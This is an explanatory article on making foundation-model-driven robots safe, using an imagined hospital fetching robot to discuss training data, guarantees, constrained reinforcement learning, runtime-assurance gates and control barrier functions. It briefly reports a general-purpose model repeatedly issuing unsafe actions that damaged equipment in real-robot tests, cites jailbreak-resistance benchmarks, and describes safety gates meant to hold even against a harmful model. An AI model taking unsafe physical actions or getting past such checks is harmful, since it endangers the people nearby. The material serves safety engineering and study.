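# Safety requirements for robots run by foundation models: training data, guarantees, uncertainty and real-time execution

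## What a foundation-model robot is and what safety-critical use demands of it

A foundation model is a large neural network that its developers first train on broad data, mostly text and images from the internet, and then adapt to many tasks. In a foundation-model robot, such a network does some of the processing that turns camera images into motor commands. Most robots now in use don't have one. *What “Safe Robot” Means* (Rachman, Lemon and Brady, 2026) puts the number of single-purpose industrial robots, such as those that spray-paint cars or assemble circuit boards, at around 5 million. A factory can keep people out of reach of these machines. Foundation models are appealing because they let a robot follow instructions in ordinary language in a cluttered room with people in it, but a mistake there can hurt someone.

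Our example is an imaginary robot with wheels and one arm that fetches things on a hospital ward. It drives at 1.2 m/s, a normal walking pace, and makes 10,000 movements a day, counting every reach, grasp, turn and handover. Such a robot is plausible. Rachman and colleagues imagine humanoids doing much the same work in care homes in 2036, and they mention today's early attempts at robotic medical assistants.

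### From the camera to the motors

Suppose a nurse asks the ward robot to bring a cup of water to bed 4. Cameras capture images, and sensors in the joints measure the joints' positions and speeds, which roboticists call proprioception. *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (Li, Yin and colleagues, 2026) writes the observation at time t as o_t = (v_t, s_t), where v_t is the images and s_t is the state of the robot's body. An observation never includes the full state of the world. A patient behind a curtain, for example, is part of the ward's state but appears in no image.

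Perception turns the readings into objects and places, for example a cup on the trolley 70 cm away with a person next to it. A planner then splits the instruction into steps, such as driving to the trolley, grasping the cup and filling it.

A policy picks the motion for each step. It is a rule, here usually a neural network, that maps what a robot observes to what it does next. Li and colleagues write it as a probability distribution, π(a_t | o_1, …, o_t, l), which gives the probability of each possible action a_t given the observations so far and the instruction l. An action is a short list of numbers, for example how far to shift and rotate the gripper. Many policies output an action chunk, a sequence of H future actions a_t, …, a_(t+H−1) computed from a single observation. Chunks make the motion smoother and let the network run less often, but the robot carries out the later part of each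 chunk using an old observation of the ward.

The lowest layer is a fast controller, usually conventional software or a small network. It receives a target, such as a position for the gripper, calculates the joint angles that would put the gripper there (inverse kinematics) and drives the motors, correcting as it goes. *Foundation Models in Robotics* (Psiris, Argyriou and colleagues, 2026), a review of several hundred papers, notes that such control loops often run more than 50 times a second.

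Large models need this layer beneath them. 虎嗅网's *机器人领域的OpenAI，竟然是OpenAI自己？* (2026), a Chinese report on early experiments with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, describes the model controlling robot arms by outputting gripper positions, which inverse kinematics converted into joint angles. When an experimenter had Astra directly control a four-legged robot's walking at 50 commands a second, the model could not keep up and the run lasted five seconds.

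### Perceiving, planning and acting

A foundation model can fill any of three roles in this stack. Perception came first, in a phase that Psiris and colleagues date to 2018–2021. Researchers attached ready-made vision and language models to robots to recognise objects or turn spoken requests into goals, while hand-engineered software still determined how the robot moved.

Planning came next, in April 2022, with SayCan, a Google system that used a language model to break a chore into steps. Williams (2026), in *OpenAI's Astra model is shockingly good at robotics*, gives the example of a spill, where the model could work out that the robot should get a rag and go to the spill, and that a placemat would be a poor substitute for the rag. A separate program had to produce the robot's movements.

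A year later, Google researchers took a language model that could already process images and trained it to control a robot, using 130,000 robot demonstrations. The resulting model, RT-2, turned a camera image and a written instruction into a position and rotation for the gripper. The researchers called it a vision-language-action model, or VLA, and the name is now used for all models of this kind.

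Li and colleagues find that all modern VLAs have the same three parts. A visual encoder turns images into lists of numbers, a language model combines those with the instruction, and an action decoder turns the result into commands. Most VLAs learn by behaviour cloning, in which people demonstrate a task, often by steering the robot remotely, and training raises the probability that the network assigns to the demonstrated actions. Formally, training minimises the average over demonstrations of −Σ log π(a_t | o_1, …, o_t, l). This formula has no term for harm, so it does not distinguish a departure from the demonstration that spills water from one that bruises a patient.

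Current systems often combine the roles. *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) presented three Google DeepMind models in July 2026: a reasoning model that plans and talks to people, a VLA that moves the robot, and a smaller VLA that runs on the robot's own computer and needs no network. *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) announced a successor to the main VLA in November.

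Since September 2026, connecting a general-purpose model to a robot has been a serious alternative to using a robot-specific one. Earlier general-purpose models could give a robot high-level instructions, but Williams reports that GPT-6 Astra specifies the exact positions the gripper should move to, and it briefly led a robot-control benchmark ahead of specialised VLAs. Google's Gemini 4 Argon works in a similar way. *Gemini 4 Argon for Robotics* (Rao, 2026) describes it controlling a four-legged Spot robot with an arm to throw cans into a pedal bin, after practice in a simulated copy of the bin the model had built.

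These models are improving quickly. The company XDOF tests them on sixteen two-arm tasks with real robots, thirty tries per task. According to 凤凰网's *GPT-6.2 Astra再次暴击具身模型* (2026), GPT-6 Astra averaged 19.6% success on this test, and GPT-6.2 Astra reached 41.2% two months later.

The two kinds of model have different safety weaknesses. A VLA can be small enough to run on board, but its physical skills come from a limited stock of demonstrations. A general-purpose model contains far more knowledge of what things are and what they are for, but Williams found that Astra paused for seconds at a time between movements. Astra is also much too large to run on a robot, so the ward robot would depend on a network connection to a distant data centre.

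### Why an action is not like a sentence

A use is safety-critical when a wrong action can injure someone. People tolerate many errors from foundation models in other uses. *Foundation Models in Robotics* (Firoozi, Tucker and colleagues, 2023), an earlier survey with the same main title as the 2026 review, explains why that tolerance doesn't extend to safety-critical uses. Language models produce statements that are false, inconsistent or physically impossible. A person can check a chatbot's output as it appears, but when a robot acts among people on a model's output, nobody reads that output before it takes effect. Li and colleagues add that no content filter can undo a physical action.

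Having a supervisor approve every movement would require one approval every 8.6 seconds on the ward, day and night, so the robot would hardly save the nurse any work. Errors also compound. If a misjudged grasp tilts the cup, the next observation shows a scene that did not occur in the demonstrations, and the policy has to choose its next action from there.

Rachman and colleagues calculate that a robot that makes 10,000 movements a day and acts as intended 99% of the time would make 100 mistakes a day. They write that this could be costly in a factory and deadly in a hospital. At that rate, the ward robot would make a mistake about every 15 minutes. To make only one mistake a year, it would have to act as intended in all but one of 3.65 million movements, or about 99.99997% of the time.

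Companies now report figures like 99%. Robotics and Automation News (2026) gives that success rate for Generalist AI's GEN-1 model on certain tasks, up from around 64% for its predecessor. But this is a rate per task, while the earlier calculation used a rate per movement. If fetching a cup takes twenty movements and every one has to go right, 99% success on the task implies about 99.95% per movement, which would mean 5 mistakes a day on the ward instead of 100. A success rate on one task is also a poor guide to the rate on another. In the experiments that 虎嗅网 describes, GPT-6 Astra put a red block in a bowl in 19 of 20 tries but fitted a round puzzle piece into its slot in only 2 of 20.

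The bigger problem is that a success rate doesn't measure safety. Most of the 100 mistakes would hurt nobody, since a dropped towel counts as much as a shove. And if the robot knocks over a patient's drip stand while bringing water to bed 4, the delivery still counts as a success. The calculation shows how quickly small error rates add up, but not how many people would be injured, which depends on which mistakes the robot makes and who is nearby.

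### The four demands

In the abstract of their December 2023 paper, Firoozi and colleagues named scarce robot data, safety guarantees and uncertainty quantification, and real-time execution as the main open problems. Their introduction instead lists five challenges, replacing guarantees with "safety evaluation" and adding the variety of robots and surroundings. These problems create four demands for a robot that can injure people.

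A foundation model learns from examples, so a safety-critical robot needs training data that covers dangerous situations. Such data is scarce because each recording takes a real robot and usually a human operator, and nobody deliberately causes a collision with a patient to record it. Open X-Embodiment, a collection that many VLAs learn from, pools about a million demonstrations from 22 types of robot, which is very little compared with the text and images on the internet. Psiris and colleagues point out that collections of this kind contain almost no recordings of failure and recovery and are heavily skewed towards table-top tasks.

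Safety-critical use demands a guarantee that someone can check. A formal guarantee is a proof that a property holds in every case covered by stated assumptions. Suppose the ward robot's scanner detects every stationary obstacle within two metres, and its brakes always slow it by at least 1 m/s². From 1.2 m/s, it then needs at most 1.2²/(2 × 1) = 0.72 m to stop once braking begins. If it starts braking before it has travelled the remaining 1.28 m, it never hits such an obstacle. The proof does not cover a wet floor on which the brakes slow the robot by less than 1 m/s².

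A statistical guarantee is a bound on how often failure occurs, valid with a stated confidence for situations like those sampled. For example, a test might show with 95% confidence that fewer than one delivery in a thousand ends in a collision on wards like those in the test. A proof is hard to obtain for a large model because it would have to cover billions of parameters and every image a camera can produce. A statistical guarantee is also hard to obtain, since a test sample can easily miss errors that nobody knew to look for. The guarantees that Firoozi and colleagues discuss in detail are statistical, and much of their advice concerns testing before deployment and monitoring afterwards.

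**The robot needs reliable uncertainty estimates.** Firoozi and colleagues give the example of a car's vision model that returns the set {pedestrian, bicyclist}, so that the car can act in a way that suits both. On the ward, a robot whose model returns {water, disinfectant} should stop and ask. This works only if the estimates are calibrated, meaning that predictions given 90% confidence are correct 90% of the time.

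Calibration is hard to maintain in a large model because it can fail under distribution shift, when the robot meets situations that differ from those in its training or calibration data. A new brand of bottle can cause such a shift, and so can the robot's own movements, since they determine what its cameras see next.

A robot in safety-critical use must make its decisions in time. Every output of a large model requires a pass through billions of parameters, often on a remote computer, and Psiris and colleagues put the resulting delay at hundreds of milliseconds to several seconds. The ward robot travels 2.4 m in two seconds. Firoozi and colleagues suggested a simpler fallback mode that uses only the robot's own computer and takes over when the network fails.

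Psiris and colleagues, writing in April 2026, still list all four problems as unsolved. Their open challenges include rare events, inference speed and poor uncertainty estimates, and they treat formal verification as future work. Their review is better evidence that the problems remain unsolved than of how much progress has been made on each. For example, it relies on Firoozi and colleagues and the 2023 RT-2 paper for its figures on delay, and it appeared before general-purpose models began to control robot arms directly.

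### Where assurance should come from

People who accept all four demands still disagree about which part of the system should meet them. Researchers who train safety constraints into VLAs, work that Psiris and colleagues want extended, want the model itself to meet them, because recognizing that disinfectant does not belong in a drinking cup requires knowing what the objects are. Control theorists prefer to put a safety filter behind the model, a separate component that checks each proposed action and changes it as little as needed to keep the robot in a safe set of states. Anirudha Majumdar, a Princeton roboticist who co-wrote the 2023 survey, is among those who want measured error rates and a robot that asks for help when it is unsure, using methods such as conformal prediction. Many machinery-safety engineers and standards writers would keep learned models out of safety functions altogether,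 so that protective stops and other parts meant to prevent injury work the same way whatever the model does.

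## The case for training safety into the model

Researchers who want the model itself to keep people safe start from semantic hazards. These are dangers that depend on what things are and mean, such as handing a knife to a toddler, and a distance sensor cannot detect them. On the ward, a cup of disinfectant can have the same shape and weight as a cup of water, and the robot would carry either one to bed 4 along the same path at the same speed. A safety check that uses only distances, speeds and forces receives the same numbers in both cases, so however well it is tuned, it must allow both deliveries or block both.

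An engineer adding a list of forbidden combinations would already have 12,000 pairs to consider if the ward has 300 kinds of object and 40 kinds of person or place to bring them to. Many of these pairs are safe in some cases and not in others. A glass of water is harmless to most patients but dangerous to one about to have a general anaesthetic.

A foundation model already has some knowledge of physical hazards before safety training, because the text and images it learned from include many examples of poisons, allergies, hot pans and frayed cables. Google DeepMind's *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics* gives an example in which a model processes a video of an accident about to happen, identifies electric shock as the risk and puts the last possible moment to intervene at 3.5 seconds.

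Supporters can add that skill also prevents ordinary accidents. A robot that grips a cup properly doesn't spill hot tea on anyone, and a robot that takes the whole scene into account can choose a safe route from the start, whereas a protective stop only interrupts an unsafe one. On this view, the way to make a robot safe is to use more data, more capable models and training that penalises harm.

The argument shows that something in the system has to understand the scene, but not that it has to be the network that moves the arm, since a second model could check that network's plans. Supporters can reply that the checker would need as much knowledge as the policy, so developers may as well train safety into the policy. That is mainly a point about cost, and a hospital might well pay for two models.

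### Where robot data comes from

A VLA learns from recordings called episodes. An episode contains the instruction and, for each time step, the camera images, the joint positions and the command that the robot received. At ten steps a second, a 30-second episode gives 300 pairs of observation and action. The commands are the hard part to collect. Web text already contains the next word that a language model has to predict, but the web has no comparable supply of motor commands.

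Companies have recorded a lot of robot data since Open X-Embodiment pooled about a million demonstrations. One open VLA was trained on about 20,000 hours of recordings from nine types of robot. Generalist AI, the company behind GEN-1, announced in November 2025 that it had 270,000 hours and was adding 10,000 a week. At that pace it would have about 800,000 hours by now.

Web text datasets are still far larger than robot datasets. FineWeb, a public collection, holds about 15 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), or roughly 11 trillion words. Reading it at 250 words a minute would take about 750 million hours, roughly a thousand times as long as playing back even 800,000 hours of robot recordings.

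Robot data comes from four main sources, which differ in what a model can learn from them about safety. In teleoperation, a person steers the robot remotely. The resulting data includes exact commands for that robot's body and captures how it behaves in contact with objects. But teleoperation is expensive, and a careful operator produces few accidents to learn from.

Human video is cheap and plentiful, and it shows real homes and hospitals, including people dropping things and getting hurt. But it doesn't record motor commands or forces, and a human hand moves differently from a gripper. A model can learn from video that a full cup spills when tilted, but not how firmly a particular gripper should hold it.

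In simulation, a robot can make dangerous mistakes many times, such as knocking over a patient, without hurting anyone. But simulators only approximate friction, liquids, cloth and human behaviour, which matter a great deal on a hospital ward. Building the scenes also used to take a lot of manual work, but this is changing. Williams expects roboticists to use GPT-6 Astra to generate new simulation environments and training data.

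Deployed robots record real working conditions at very low cost. A thousand ward robots working around the clock would produce 270,000 hours of recordings in about eleven days. They would also record their own failures, which existing collections mostly lack. EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Releases Benchmark for Robotics Jailbreak Resistance* (2026) reports a 96% success rate in a pick-and-pack pilot at Mercedes-Benz involving Gemini Robotics 2.5, which implies four failures to study in every hundred attempts. However, a company has to deploy the robot before it has the data that would make the robot safe. That risk is easier to accept in a factory that keeps people at a distance than on a ward. Even a large fleet may also rarely encounter the worst hazards.

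### How far more data goes

More data does make robot models better. Generalist reported in the same announcement that its model's error in predicting actions fell along a power law as the pretraining data grew, so each doubling of the data cut the error by about the same fraction. The same pattern made developers of language models confident enough to spend billions on scaling up.

Under a power law, reaching a very low mistake rate takes a very large amount of data. Getting the ward robot from 5 mistakes a day to one a year means cutting the rate by a factor of 1,825. If mistakes fell with the square root of the amount of data, which would be a faster improvement than is typical for language models, the developers would need 1,825², or about 3.3 million, times as much data. Prediction error is not the same as a count of mistakes, so this is only a rough illustration, but it suggests that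 collecting more of the same recordings will not be enough.

Recent progress has come largely from general-purpose models rather than specialised robot models. Playground, a company that evaluates robot models, combines results from many benchmarks into one index and measures a model's strength by its odds of outscoring a rival. Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) finds that the best model's odds rose more than ninefold in the three months to November 2026, after rising 2.4-fold in the preceding 12 months. On five benchmarks Playground has followed since January 2025, the best policy now reaches a success rate of 80% or more on 43% of the tasks, up from 25% three months earlier. General-purpose models produced most of the jump and now rank first and second, while specialised robot models are still improving at the older, slower pace.

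### General-purpose models as controllers

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *An Unexpected Robot Policy*, tested whether a language model could control a robot with no robot-specific training and no learned policy between the model and the arms. GPT-6 Astra again chose gripper positions, this time from three camera images and the positions of both arms, and conventional software moved the arms there. The model tried each of RoboDojo's 42 simulated manipulation tasks fifty times.

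Astra averaged 22.48% success, compared with 19.34% for the highest-ranked of 40 public robot policies. The earlier GPT-5.5 scored 0.88% with the same set-up, so the software around the model does not explain the result.

The average combines very different results. On open-ended tasks, where the robot has to work out from words or images what to do, Astra succeeded 31% of the time and the highest-ranked robot policy about 2% of the time. On precision tasks, Astra succeeded 4% of the time and the best robot policy about 20%. Astra succeeded in 4% of its attempts to pour liquid into a cup, which the ward robot would do all day, while the best robot policy succeeded in 42%.

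Success rates have also risen on real arms. On Ember-0, an XDOF benchmark, success doubled in two months, from 19.6% to 41.2%, far more than chance would produce over 480 trials. 凤凰网 reports that six workstations can run all 480 trials in a day while people mark failed grasps and collisions. The gains include delicate tasks such as picking up bread with tongs, where success went from 10% to 90%. The newer model also unfolded a T-shirt, which no model had done in 143 earlier attempts.

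The models can score even higher with help. In *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* (2026), a research team let Astra study each benchmark's training demonstrations beforehand and write itself notes, reference motions and code. The team then froze this material, left the model's weights unchanged and allowed up to ten times the usual number of steps. Astra reached 81.9% on RoboDojo. The team measured the effect of the preparation separately on four tasks from a humanoid benchmark, where success rose from 70.8% to 90.8% within the normal number of steps.

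Demonstrations don't always help. When Zhang and colleagues showed Astra a single example from a different layout of the same task, its success rate fell from 22.9% to 17.9%, and a written description of the example lowered it to 12.9%. Astra may have copied positions from the example that were wrong for the new layout, though they did not test this separately. The joint team found large gains where the demonstrations closely matched the test and much smaller gains where they matched less closely. These results suggest that Astra can make good use of many closely matching demonstrations but learns little from a single one that doesn't match closely.

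Robots can now do some tasks without first learning from many recordings of robots doing similar things. But three facts support a narrower version of the claim that robot data is the bottleneck.

- Policies trained on robot data still did better than GPT-6 Astra at precise movement, and combining the two worked well. The Galbot Team's *Systematically Exploring the Capabilities of GPT-6 Astra as Embodied Policies* (2026) reports 48% success on a subset of RoboDojo when Astra worked together with π0.5, a specialised VLA. The combination used 625 million tokens where Astra alone used 1.13 billion.
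- The newest general-purpose models may have had robot training after all. A language model's skill at coding usually predicts its skill with robots, but GPT-6.2 Astra rates 382 points above that prediction on Playground's index, equivalent to about nine times the expected odds. Playground believes that the labs now fine-tune their models for robots, though it says its public results can't confirm the cause.
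- On real robots, the joint team found demonstrations expensive or unavailable, so the preparation that worked so well in simulation is often not an option.

Letting the model practise for itself could get around the last problem, and benchmark designers are already testing this. In the test described in Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026), a model gets five practice episodes per task with a simulated humanoid, keeps only the notes and code it wrote, and is then tested in ten new scenes with different rooms and lighting.

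These results are encouraging about semantic hazards but less so about everything else. The knowledge that disinfectant is poisonous comes with the general-purpose model and needs no robot data, but moving an arm safely among people is a separate skill. Zhang and colleagues stopped their tests on real robots because Astra repeatedly issued unsafe actions, some of which damaged equipment, though nobody was hurt. The model seemed to them to interpret its tasks more reliably than it carried them out safely.

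The joint team saw a related weakness in Astra, which could focus on the current step and lose track of other changes it had made, such as leaving a refrigerator open. Its high simulated scores also depended partly on retrying, which cannot undo some actions, such as giving a patient a drink. The team found that safety and mechanical limits also rule out much of this retrying on real hardware.

### Training with written rules

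A robot's model can encode the fact that disinfectant is poisonous, and the robot can still hand it over when told to. Developers therefore try to make the model act on such knowledge, and one approach is to give it written rules. Google's *Gemini Robotics を発表、AI を物理世界へ*, the Japanese announcement of the first Gemini Robotics models, describes earlier research in which a "robot constitution" inspired by Isaac Asimov's three laws of robotics steered a language model towards safer tasks. Google's researchers then built a framework that generates such constitutions from data, as rules in ordinary language that people can edit. They also released a dataset, ASIMOV, for measuring how safe a robot's choices are.

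The ASIMOV data consists of undesirable situations generated from pictures of real scenes and from hospitals' reports of injuries. This partly solves the problem that nobody can film a robot injuring a patient, because a model can learn about a scald from a written report. With the best generated constitution, the tested model's answers matched human judgements in 84.3% of cases. That was better than with no constitution or with one written by people, but about one answer in six still disagreed with human judgements. The work dates from early 2025, and models have improved a lot since.

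Developers can put a constitution in the prompt, so that the model processes the rules each time before it acts, or use it in training. In training, the model proposes plans for many situations, a person or another model grades them against the rules, and plans with good grades become more likely. Rules in the prompt are easy to change, but the rest of the prompt also influences what the model does. After training, the behaviour no longer depends on having the rules in the prompt, but changing a rule means training the model again.

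Google DeepMind has built two further tests on this work. One of them, ASIMOV-Agentic, came out in July 2026 with Gemini Robotics 2. Google DeepMind (2026) describes it as a benchmark for managing safety and resolving uncertainty when a model acts as an agent. According to The Next Web's *Google’s new AI can now walk a humanoid across the room*, the benchmark tests, among other things, whether the reasoning model flags impossible tasks and asks a person for help. Google DeepMind calls the model its safest reasoning model yet, and says it is better at detecting when a person is close and stopping until the area is clear.

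The second test, ASIMOV-Jailbreak, was released in November with Gemini Robotics 2.5, which Parada presents as an improvement in dexterity, reliability and safety. A jailbreak is an input designed to make a model break its rules. EconoTimes reports 99.5% resistance, but attributes the figure to Gemini 4 Argon, a general-purpose model, not the VLA that moves the robot. A 0.5% failure rate is low for a single attempt, but if attempts were independent, someone who tried 200 times would have a 63% chance of getting through at least once. Even a model that refuses every harmful request can cause accidents, such as scalding a patient.

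Google has done as much as any company to train safety into robot models, but it still treats that training as one safeguard among several. When it announced its first robot models, Google mentioned established measures such as collision avoidance and limits on contact force, and said the reasoning model can work with safety-critical controllers specific to each robot. Google DeepMind also states that the feature that stops the robot when someone enters its work area is "not a guaranteed safety-rated system".

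### Limiting harm during training

Rules written in words work best for choices a model can put into words. For movements, researchers use reinforcement learning, in which the policy tries actions and training strengthens those that earn a high reward. Rewarding success alone would teach the ward robot to push past people if that got the water delivered. In constrained reinforcement learning, designers measure harm separately from reward and set a limit on it.

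SafeVLA, a 2025 method from researchers at Peking University, applies this idea to VLAs. Li and colleagues describe its objective as a constrained Markov decision process, the standard mathematical form for such problems. Let τ be one run of the policy π_θ, where θ stands for the network's weights. At step t the robot earns a task reward r_t and incurs costs c_t^(1), …, c_t^(m), one for each kind of harm. The discount factor γ, a number slightly below 1, makes later steps count for less. The expected reward and the expected cost of type j are

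J_R(θ) = E[Σ_t γ^t r_t]  and  J_j(θ) = E[Σ_t γ^t c_t^(j)],

where E is the average over runs of the policy. Training then tries to

maximise J_R(θ) subject to J_j(θ) ≤ d_j for j = 1, …, m,

where d_j is the budget for harm of type j.

Neural networks are hard to train under strict limits, so researchers turn the limits into prices. The Lagrangian form of the problem is

min over λ ≥ 0, max over θ, of J_R(θ) − Σ_j λ_j (J_j(θ) − d_j).

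Each λ_j is the penalty for one unit of harm. Training alternates between improving the policy with the penalties held fixed and updating the penalties, typically by λ_j ← max(0, λ_j + η(J_j(θ) − d_j)), where η is a small step size. The penalty rises while J_j(θ) exceeds the limit d_j and falls while it is below the limit.

Suppose the robot receives a reward of 1 for each delivery on the ward and a penalty of λ for each collision. It could take a shortcut that raises its success rate by 5 percentage points and its collision rate by 1 percentage point. At λ = 2, the shortcut gains 0.05 − 2 × 0.01 = 0.03, so the policy learns to take it. If that puts the policy over its collision limit, λ increases. At λ = 20, the shortcut loses 0.15, and the policy learns to avoid it. Because λ adjusts during training, the designers don't have to guess the right penalty in advance, as they would with a fixed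 penalty for each collision.

*ShieldVLA* (2026), which proposes a rival method, lists the known drawbacks. The penalty weights can oscillate, because a high weight makes the policy too cautious, the weight then drops, and the policy takes too many risks again. The results are also sensitive to settings such as η.

Li and colleagues describe SafeVLA's pipeline, which defines what counts as unsafe, deliberately provokes unsafe behaviour, turns it into costs and evaluates the policy in many scenarios. Provoking unsafe behaviour is important because a policy cannot learn to avoid a harm that never occurs in training. SafeVLA reports that its method cut the cumulative cost of safety violations by 83.58% compared with the best earlier method, with slightly higher task success, so training for safety does not have to make a robot less useful. But if the ward robot started with 5 harmful mistakes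 a day, the same reduction would still leave 0.8 a day, or about 300 a year. The reported reduction was also measured in simulated homes.

### An average is not a promise about each run

The constraint limits J_j, which is an average over runs. With a budget of d = 0.01, a cost of 1 per collision and no discounting, it allows one delivery in a hundred to end in a collision. At twenty movements per delivery, the ward robot makes 500 deliveries a day, so it could hit five people a day and stay within budget. The average also doesn't distinguish several minor collisions from one serious injury. Over a thousand deliveries, ten light bumps that cost 1 each and a single injury that costs 10 both average exactly 0.01, so both satisfy the constraint.

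Discounting weakens the limit further. With γ = 0.99, a collision at step 500 counts less than 1% as much as one at the start, even though the harm to the patient is the same.

Setting the budget to zero rules out harm in every run only if harm scores are never negative and their true average is exactly zero. Training can't confirm this because it estimates the average from a limited number of runs, and an estimate of zero only means that no harm occurred in those. A policy that gives every action some probability, however small, usually can't reach exactly zero anyway. As long as harm keeps occurring, the penalty for it keeps rising, and the policy may learn to avoid harm by not delivering the water at all.

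Newer methods address parts of the problem. *SafeDojo* (2026) trains the policy inside a video world model, a network that predicts what the cameras would show after a given action, and penalises predicted collisions. The policy can then learn to avoid collisions without real accidents, but it learns nothing about hazards that the world model predicts wrongly. *ShieldVLA* fine-tunes the VLA using an estimate of the safe set, the states from which the robot can still avoid harm, instead of the averaged cost. This is closer to what a hospital would want, because a state counts as unsafe even if the robot seldom reaches it. The method also uses a written rubric to derive costs from camera images, so a designer could include semantic hazards. Both the estimate of the safe set and the judgement of the images can be wrong.

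The Lagrangian multipliers apply only during training, which leaves a network that has learned to behave more safely. *VLSA* (2025), which proposes a separate safety layer, objects that the robot's behaviour then depends on probabilistic outputs, with no explicit mechanism to enforce a limit while it runs. Supporters of trained safety can answer that hospitals employ nurses without proof that they will never make a mistake. That answer is fair if the average harm is low enough and someone has measured it on real wards. SafeVLA's results don't yet meet that condition because they come from simulated homes.

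## The case for an independent safety layer around the model

Many control theorists want a separate, much simpler component to determine whether a robot's motors carry out the actions the model proposes. Hospitals similarly employ nurses without proof that they will never make a mistake, but also buy infusion pumps with hard limits on the dose.

The main reason for an independent safety layer is that it is simpler than a large model and so far easier to verify. To prove that a speed limiter keeps the robot from driving into anyone, an engineer needs only distances, speeds and the strength of the brakes. As long as the sensors measure those correctly, the proof covers any command the model can output, including one caused by a jailbreak or by a fault nobody has thought of.

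A model's confidence can't replace a proof of safety. *Silent Failures in Physical AI* (Or, 2026), a literature review, points out that the likelihood a model assigns to an action is not a safety certificate. In a model trained by behaviour cloning, that likelihood measures only how much the action resembles the demonstrations.

### A simple controller behind a complex one

Aerospace engineers call this arrangement runtime assurance. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes a case from May 2016, when a student pilot flying an F-16 over Arizona passed out in a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity. The jet dropped from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. A system called Auto GCAS then predicted that the jet would hit the ground, rolled the wings level and pulled up, recovering less than 3,000 feet above the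 ground.

Auto GCAS needed only the aircraft's position and motion, a map of the terrain and one well-tested manoeuvre, so it didn't have to detect that the pilot was unconscious. It is a fair precedent for putting the same kind of check behind a neural network, because nobody can formally verify a pilot either.

The best-known design of this kind is the Simplex architecture, which dates to 1990s work such as *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems* (Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi, 1995). Engineers first wanted it for testing new controllers on dangerous equipment and for upgrading software while a system was running, according to *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025). Simplex combines an unverified high-performance controller, a simple safe controller that often just stops the machine, and a monitor that switches between them.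 On the ward robot, the VLA would be the high-performance controller, a braking program would be the safe one, and the monitor would compare the stopping distance with the distance to the nearest obstacle. The standards body ASTM has published a standard for using this design in unmanned aircraft.

Simplex also suits a field in which models change every few months, since few hospitals could repeat a full safety assessment that often. *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation* (Wan, Xie and colleagues, 2026) gives conditions under which the safety argument still holds after engineers replace the model. The model must be able to reach the motors only through the gate. Before each decision, the gate must fix a set of permitted actions that contains no dangerous ones. The fallback must be safe from any state in which it could take over.

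Let α_t be an upper limit on the probability that the set at check t contains a dangerous action, and let η be the risk left over from the design itself, for example from the fallback. Wan and colleagues prove that the probability of any safety violation in T checks is at most

α_1 + α_2 + … + α_T + η,

whichever model is making the proposals. The limit holds even for a model that is trying to cause harm. A bad model triggers the fallback so often that the robot gets little done, but it doesn't make the robot more dangerous. Hobbs and colleagues are more cautious, and write that runtime assurance should add to confidence in the main controller and not replace it.

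The gate's own calculation should also be exact, because any chance of error in it adds to the sum. At 50 checks a second, a one-in-a-million chance of error per check would push the limit above 1 in less than six hours, and the limit would then guarantee nothing. An exact calculation adds no error, so apart from η, the remaining risk comes from wrong estimates of where things are.

### Correcting the action as little as possible

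A monitor that can only switch to the brakes is crude, and a safety filter intervenes more gently. If a_model is the action the model proposes and A is the set of actions the motors can perform, the filter outputs

a_safe = the a in A that minimises ‖a − a_model‖², subject to the robot staying in the safe set.

If the proposal already satisfies the condition, the smallest change is no change, and the filter has no effect.

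Minimal correction matters because people switch off safety systems that get in their way. Hobbs and colleagues report that the requirements for Auto GCAS were, in order, "do no harm", "do not interfere" and "prevent collisions". One pilot said a single false pull-up would probably make pilots turn the system off. The developers therefore measured when pilots themselves would pull up, and counted an automatic recovery as nuisance-free only if it began with less than 1.5 seconds to spare.

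The safe set has to exclude both collisions and states from which a collision is unavoidable. *Human-AI Safety* (2024) says the fundamental problem of safety-critical control is that an action can break no rule now and still make a later disaster unavoidable. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall and moving at 100 miles per hour. It hasn't hit anything, but no driver could stop it in time, so it is already outside the safe set.

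### How fast the ward robot may drive

Control barrier functions are a popular way to keep a robot inside its safe set. *Control Barrier Functions* (Ames, Coogan and colleagues, 2019) gives the theory. The designer chooses a function h of the state x of the robot and its surroundings so that the safe set contains exactly the states where h(x) ≥ 0. In the 1940s, the mathematician Nagumo showed that a system stays in such a set if h never decreases while the state is on the boundary, where h = 0. Applied alone, this rule would let a robot approach the boundary at full speed and then require it to stop instantly.

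A control barrier function applies a condition everywhere in the set:

dh/dt ≥ −αh,

where α is now a positive constant, measured per second, that sets how quickly the robot may use up its margin. Far from the boundary h is large and may fall quickly. As h shrinks, it has to fall more and more slowly.

The proof that this works takes two steps. Multiplying h by e^(αt) and differentiating gives

d/dt (e^(αt) h) = e^(αt) (dh/dt + αh) ≥ 0,

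so e^(αt) h never drops below its starting value h(0). Dividing by e^(αt) gives h(t) ≥ h(0) e^(−αt), which is never negative if the robot starts in the safe set. If a disturbance pushes the robot out of the set, h is negative and the condition requires it to rise, which brings the robot back towards safety.

Suppose the ward robot is driving straight at someone standing 1.0 m away, and the hospital has set a minimum distance of 0.5 m. If d is the distance to the person, then h = d − 0.5, which is currently 0.5 m. The action is the robot's speed v, and the distance shrinks at that speed, so dh/dt = −v. With α = 2 per second, the condition becomes −v ≥ −2 × 0.5, or v ≤ 1.0 m/s. The model has proposed 1.2 m/s, so the filter sends the wheels the nearest permitted speed, 1.0 m/s.

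If the person is walking towards the robot at 0.6 m/s, the distance shrinks at v + 0.6. The condition becomes v + 0.6 ≤ 1.0, so the permitted speed falls to 0.4 m/s. The same calculation gives the speed limit at other distances.

| Distance to the person | Limit if the person stands still | Limit if the person approaches at 0.6 m/s |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1.4 m | 1.8 m/s | 1.2 m/s |
| 1.1 m | 1.2 m/s | 0.6 m/s |
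| 1.0 m | 1.0 m/s | 0.4 m/s |
| 0.8 m | 0.6 m/s | 0 |
| 0.5 m | 0 | −0.6 m/s (reverse) |

The filter starts to slow the robot at 1.1 m from a stationary person and at 1.4 m from an approaching one. A larger α makes it intervene later. With α = 4, it would let the robot keep moving at 1.2 m/s until it was 0.8 m from a stationary person.

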